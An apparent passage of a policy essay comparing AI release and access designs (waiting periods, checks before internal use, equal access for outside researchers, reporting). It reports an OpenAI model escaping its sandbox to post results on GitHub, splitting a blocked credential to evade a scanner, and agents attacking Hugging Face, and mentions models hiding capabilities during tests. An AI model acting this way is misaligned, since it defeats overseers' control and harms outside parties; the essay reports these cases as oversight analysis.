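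One argument for releasing Mythos Preview soon after training is that it did not seem to pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That is a very high bar for delaying a release, since an attack can close a hospital without endangering humanity. Early release would also have taken away most of the first Glasswing partners' head start of at least 143 days, unless the public version's safeguards had held.

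Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, opposed the shutdown of Anthropic's models that June. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he argues that locking down the strongest models does not make people safer. The order he opposed cut off defenders as well as attackers, so his argument is weaker against a limited release that gives defenders access first.

A developer could also permanently keep its public models well behind its best ones, so that defenders always had better tools. The author concedes that this might be the best protection against misuse for some years. But it would be expensive and require discipline, and if a much stronger model did become public, people would have had no chance to adjust gradually.

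The author thinks the biggest drawback of public release is plausibly that it helps rival developers, which speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's advantage. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this drawback, and suggests filters that block frontier AI research, like those on Claude Fable 5. But such filters would leave the developer as the only one able to use the model for AI research, which is the use that worries the author most.

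Delaying release might also be a first step towards delaying internal use. The author calls this "very possible" and asks people who support delays for this reason to admit it, at least to themselves. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* also sees closing off public access as a step towards an eventual pause. There is a little evidence for this. The US framework for reviewing models before release reportedly limits staff access during the review, and the export controls on Fable 5 applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

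Laws that make developers liable for serious harm can discourage careless internal use, at least when the harm reaches someone outside the company. The author also worries that such laws would slow public release without affecting internal use, because internal use causes no direct harm. But within weeks, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, and California later sued the company.

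### Learning from use

OpenAI has long defended gradual public release, which it calls iterative deployment. It withheld GPT-2 at first because it feared misuse, and at that time it expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden leap. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, which would let developers learn from each one how to make the next one safe and give society time to adapt. It says it may restrict some future models to trusted users, or release only tools that a model has developed.

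In June 2026, OpenAI began the limited preview that the government had requested, and repeated in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it believes in "broad access".

OpenAI's best published evidence for learning by deployment comes from internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model behaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. It was told to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it offline, then submitted them on GitHub, following a public benchmark's instructions. On another task, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two pieces and reassembled them later.

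OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and built a monitor that examines a whole session rather than single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught much more misbehaviour. It judged everything they missed to be low-severity and then restored limited access.

OpenAI's account, published on 20 July, is good evidence that tests alone are not enough. It does not show that the public has to find the failures, because a few monitored employees found these. But limited use does not guarantee that any harm stays inside the company. On the day it published the account, OpenAI realised that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face.

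*Why we should regulate AI before development*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, treats tests before release as necessary but insufficient. Some dangers appear only in real use. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, and researchers have removed a model's safeguards by retraining it for as little as $200. A sufficiently capable model may also recognise a test and hide what it can do. Even if a failed test prevents release, the dangerous model still exists and someone could steal it.

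The centre therefore wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build, and to require safety guarantees before development starts. *AI governance challenges part 2*, from the Centre for Future Generations, also supports safety assessments before release, outside audits and liability for harm. The centre and the AI Futures author both think the most important decision comes well before release, but they disagree about whether to keep a check before release when nobody has made that earlier decision. The centre has the better case for models that would greatly help attackers, because a late check can still stop some misuse. A long delay is harder to justify for other models.

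Mills reported in November that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared some unreleased models were too unsafe to ever release. A rule that applied only to public release would let both companies keep using such models internally for as long as they liked. AI Futures suggests that a model that is unacceptably risky to use may be too dangerous even to train.

### The case against secret development

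In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued more broadly against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project, which he leads. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first appeared. He expected them to hide AGI for longer, while it automated their research, because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and being shut down by the government.

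Only a few dozen people would then judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects company leaders to bring in the White House, because a president who already knew about the project would be less likely to side with a whistleblower. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that its makers believe is safe. If the system were in fact safe, the same few people could use it to gain unprecedented power.

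He once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race to build AGI. He changed his mind after concluding that companies were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China would find out anyway. He points out that the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish their best internal scores on important capabilities, explain publicly why their systems are safe, and let employees criticise the explanation without needing approval. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use, but the parameters would stay secret. He admits that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, and he is less confident in these measures than in the general argument.

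Soviet spying is a poor guide to what American companies know about one another. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence to avoid helping its competitors, so at least one company believes its secrets still matter. Kokotajlo's point about small groups is stronger, because in 2026 the White House did not publish its framework for reviewing models and told the largest companies more about it than it told the public.

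His group's later plan, *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would make almost all frontier AI research public immediately, except the parameters and some data, under an agreement between the United States and China. The group estimates very roughly that 67% of new algorithms would leak to covert projects this way, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed data centres. The group accepts the leaks because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects.

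### Equal access for outside researchers

Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers are one version of a narrower idea: giving selected outsiders the same models as a developer's staff. Nardo (2026), in *Third-party model access*, calls this "model access parity". In the longer forum post, Nardo argues that outside groups will soon be able to spend billions of dollars on AI labour, and that this would be useful whatever they worked on. If insiders' uplift grows faster than outsiders' as sharply as Nardo expects, equal access could help these groups more than a tenfold increase in staff would. It would also be easier to secure now, while outsiders are not far behind, than to regain later.

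One commenter adds that most good safety work will probably happen outside the leading company when it matters most. Only one of the several frontier developers can lead, so even a safety researcher at one of them will probably be an outsider to the leader. The same commenter expects developers to need to trust their own employees less over time. The secure systems they build for that purpose would make it easier to give outsiders access.

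Nardo's deliberately long list of possible recipients includes testers such as METR and Apollo, forecasters such as Epoch AI, academic laboratories, groups working on defences against cyberattacks and disease, and the foundations that fund them. It leaves out the public and rival developers, and mostly leaves out governments, which can put pressure on developers in other ways. Giving access to three to five of the most important groups might achieve most of the benefit. That would be a sensible start, though a short list would probably favour groups that developers already know.

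To Nardo's knowledge, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute could study unreleased models but could not use the best ones to speed up their own research. A group allowed only to test models would have slower tools than the fast-moving company it was checking.

Security is the obvious obstacle, since each new user could give thieves another way to reach the model, but the risk may be manageable. The commenter thinks a developer could give outsiders access without much additional risk if they numbered about a fifth of the employees with access. Many of the groups already protect unreleased models during tests.

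But better security may not be enough to get access. Senior employees at developers told Nardo that security was the most useful thing outside groups could work on. Anthropic then chose its Glasswing partners mainly for the importance of their software, and the export controls made nationality the deciding factor. A research group that had spent a year earning a security certificate would still have been left out. Nardo therefore advises groups to make easy improvements in advance but otherwise to deal with obstacles as they arise.

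**Price** could exclude smaller groups. Mythos Preview charges $125 per million tokens it produces, so a team using a billion of them a month would pay $125,000 a month, plus the charge for the text it sent to the model. Nardo suggests that donors who expect to spend heavily on computing power invest in it now, so that their funds grow if its price rises. Otherwise governments or developers would have to subsidise access.

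A group may also come to depend on the developer it is supposed to check. If its researchers work ten times as fast with an unreleased model, losing access would cut their output by 90%, which gives them a strong reason to avoid offending the company. The risk is greater than for a tester who needs the model only for an occasional report, because losing access would slow all the group's work. Developers might also prefer to help groups whose findings they expect to like.

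One commenter wants outside access to be as cheap and low-risk for developers as possible, because such access depends entirely on their goodwill. This may win more access at first, but outsiders would still depend on that goodwill. It would help more if developers published access rules in advance, with stated grounds for withdrawal and a right of appeal to someone outside the company. Access to several developers' models would also help more, since no single company could then cut off a critic completely.

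### Five designs and the timing condition

The invented example from earlier helps compare the main proposals. A model is ready for staff on day 0. If none of the proposals is adopted, outsiders get it on day 60 and the public on day 70. Outsiders need 28 days for assessment and 14 for a response.

| Design | Outsiders get access | Staff can use the model | Outside response ready | Public release | Exclusive-use period |
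|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Day 60 | Day 0 | Day 102 | Day 70 | 70 days |
| Waiting period before release | Day 60 | Day 0 | Day 102 | Day 102 | 102 days |
| Check before internal use | Day 0 | Day 42 | Day 42 | Day 112 | 70 days |
| Public release before use in AI research | Day 60 | Day 0, but day 70 for AI research | Day 102 | Day 70 | 70 days, but none for AI research |
| Equal access for selected researchers | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 42 | Day 70 | 70 days |
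| Reporting without delay | Day 60, with a report by day 30 | Day 0 | Day 88 at best | Day 70 | 70 days |

A **waiting period** satisfies the timing condition for misuse by the public, but it leaves the access lag at 60 days and gives the developer 32 more days of exclusive use. Giving outsiders access by day 28 would avoid the extra delay. The US government has already enforced such waits by improvised means. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to give it formal power to do so, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. During the wait, the developer loses sales and the public goes without the model. If one developer or country doesn't take part, attackers can use its model instead, while the companies that comply still get extra time alone with theirs.

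With a **check before internal use**, outsiders get the model 42 days before most staff, so the access lag is negative. The check delays the whole schedule but need not lengthen the exclusive-use period, which would shrink to 28 days if the developer prepared for release during the check and still released on day 70. Of the five designs, only this one meets the deadline for harms inside the company. METR has long argued that such harms can arise before release.

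Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's AI Act may cover models that companies never release, so the EU might be able to enforce a check. But officials would first have to know that a model existed.

Such a check would slow a developer's research. If the new model would raise the developer's research speed from 1.5 to 2 times the old rate, waiting 42 days to use it would set the developer back by 21 days of progress at the old rate. A developer or country that stayed out would gain that much with every new model. The check would also miss some failures, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's checks did. It would work better if it allowed limited, monitored use in low-stakes work and delayed only wider use and use in AI research until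 outsiders had finished testing the model.

For models that can do most or all of AI research, the AI Futures author prefers **public release before use in AI research**. This policy removes the developer's head start where it matters most. But it also gives the company a reason to rush its tests, because it can't use the model for research until the release. In the example, the outside response is still 32 days late. An enforcer would have to inspect internal records to see what staff used the model for, and decide whether a filtered version counted as a release. If it did, a company could publish something like Fable 5 and use the unfiltered model for research.

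The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), goes further in his advice to people who want to slow self-improving AI, though he is not one of them. He suggests they bar the company with the best model from using it for frontier research, while letting everyone else do so. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?* describes a rule that would open internal models mainly to rival developers, and possibly to trusted outside testers. For example, Google could use Anthropic's coding model and spend its own money on scientific data, so Anthropic would gain less from building the best research tool. The hope is that all developers would then invest less in automating AI research.

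The author concedes that the rule would probably speed up progress at first, because lagging companies could catch up, and that companies would still want good coding models to sell. Regulators would also have to stop developers from giving rivals a weakened version or charging absurd prices. If the rule covered only American companies, Chinese ones could keep automating their research in private, and the United States would lose some of its lead. Full public release has a similar weakness, since a company that did not take part could use everyone else's models without sharing its own.

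**Equal access for selected researchers** cuts their access lag to zero without changing the public's wait. Their findings could be ready 28 days before release, but would be useful only if they reached someone able to act. Contracts could enforce equal access now, and the EU's Code of Practice already sets terms for testers' access, though not for using a model in their own research. The drawbacks are security risks, the computing power needed and dependence on developers. Of the options, this one would suffer least if a developer didn't take part, because researchers could still use the other companies' models.

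Requiring reports without delaying release or internal use is the least burdensome design. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* offers three ways to close what it calls the "undisclosed-models loophole". Officials could extend the voluntary US framework to internal models, require companies to hand over any model that matches or beats their previous best on the government's classified tests, or ask for reports, perhaps monthly, on the best internal models. The institute has supported the Trump administration's AI policy, so the administration's critics are not the only ones calling for earlier disclosure. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that covers AI's role in building new models.

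A report does not let anyone test the model. OpenAI, for example, announced its o3 model in December 2024 but did not release it until four months later. In the example timeline, a report on day 30 lets officials prepare their response early, but the assessment still ends 18 days after release. If outsiders also got access on day 30, the process would end on day 72, only two days after release. The institute's threshold might also miss a model that was much better at AI research, because the classified tests cover hacking. Kokotajlo's objection applies too, since reports that only the executive branch can read still leave few people informed.

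If a company stays out of a voluntary scheme, officials learn nothing about its models. The institute cites Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, and says the government has no visibility into the company. A legal duty would solve that problem for American companies, but officials would have to rely on an agreement or on spies to learn about foreign ones.

Some of the designs work better together. A developer could report a new model on day 0 and give selected researchers access the same day, while its own staff used the model only for monitored, low-stakes work. If the outside response was ready on day 42, the developer could start using the model for AI research then and still release it publicly on day 70. It would have the model to itself for AI research for 28 days instead of 70. It would lose six weeks of faster research with each new model, so it would have little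 reason to agree unless its closest rivals had to do the same.
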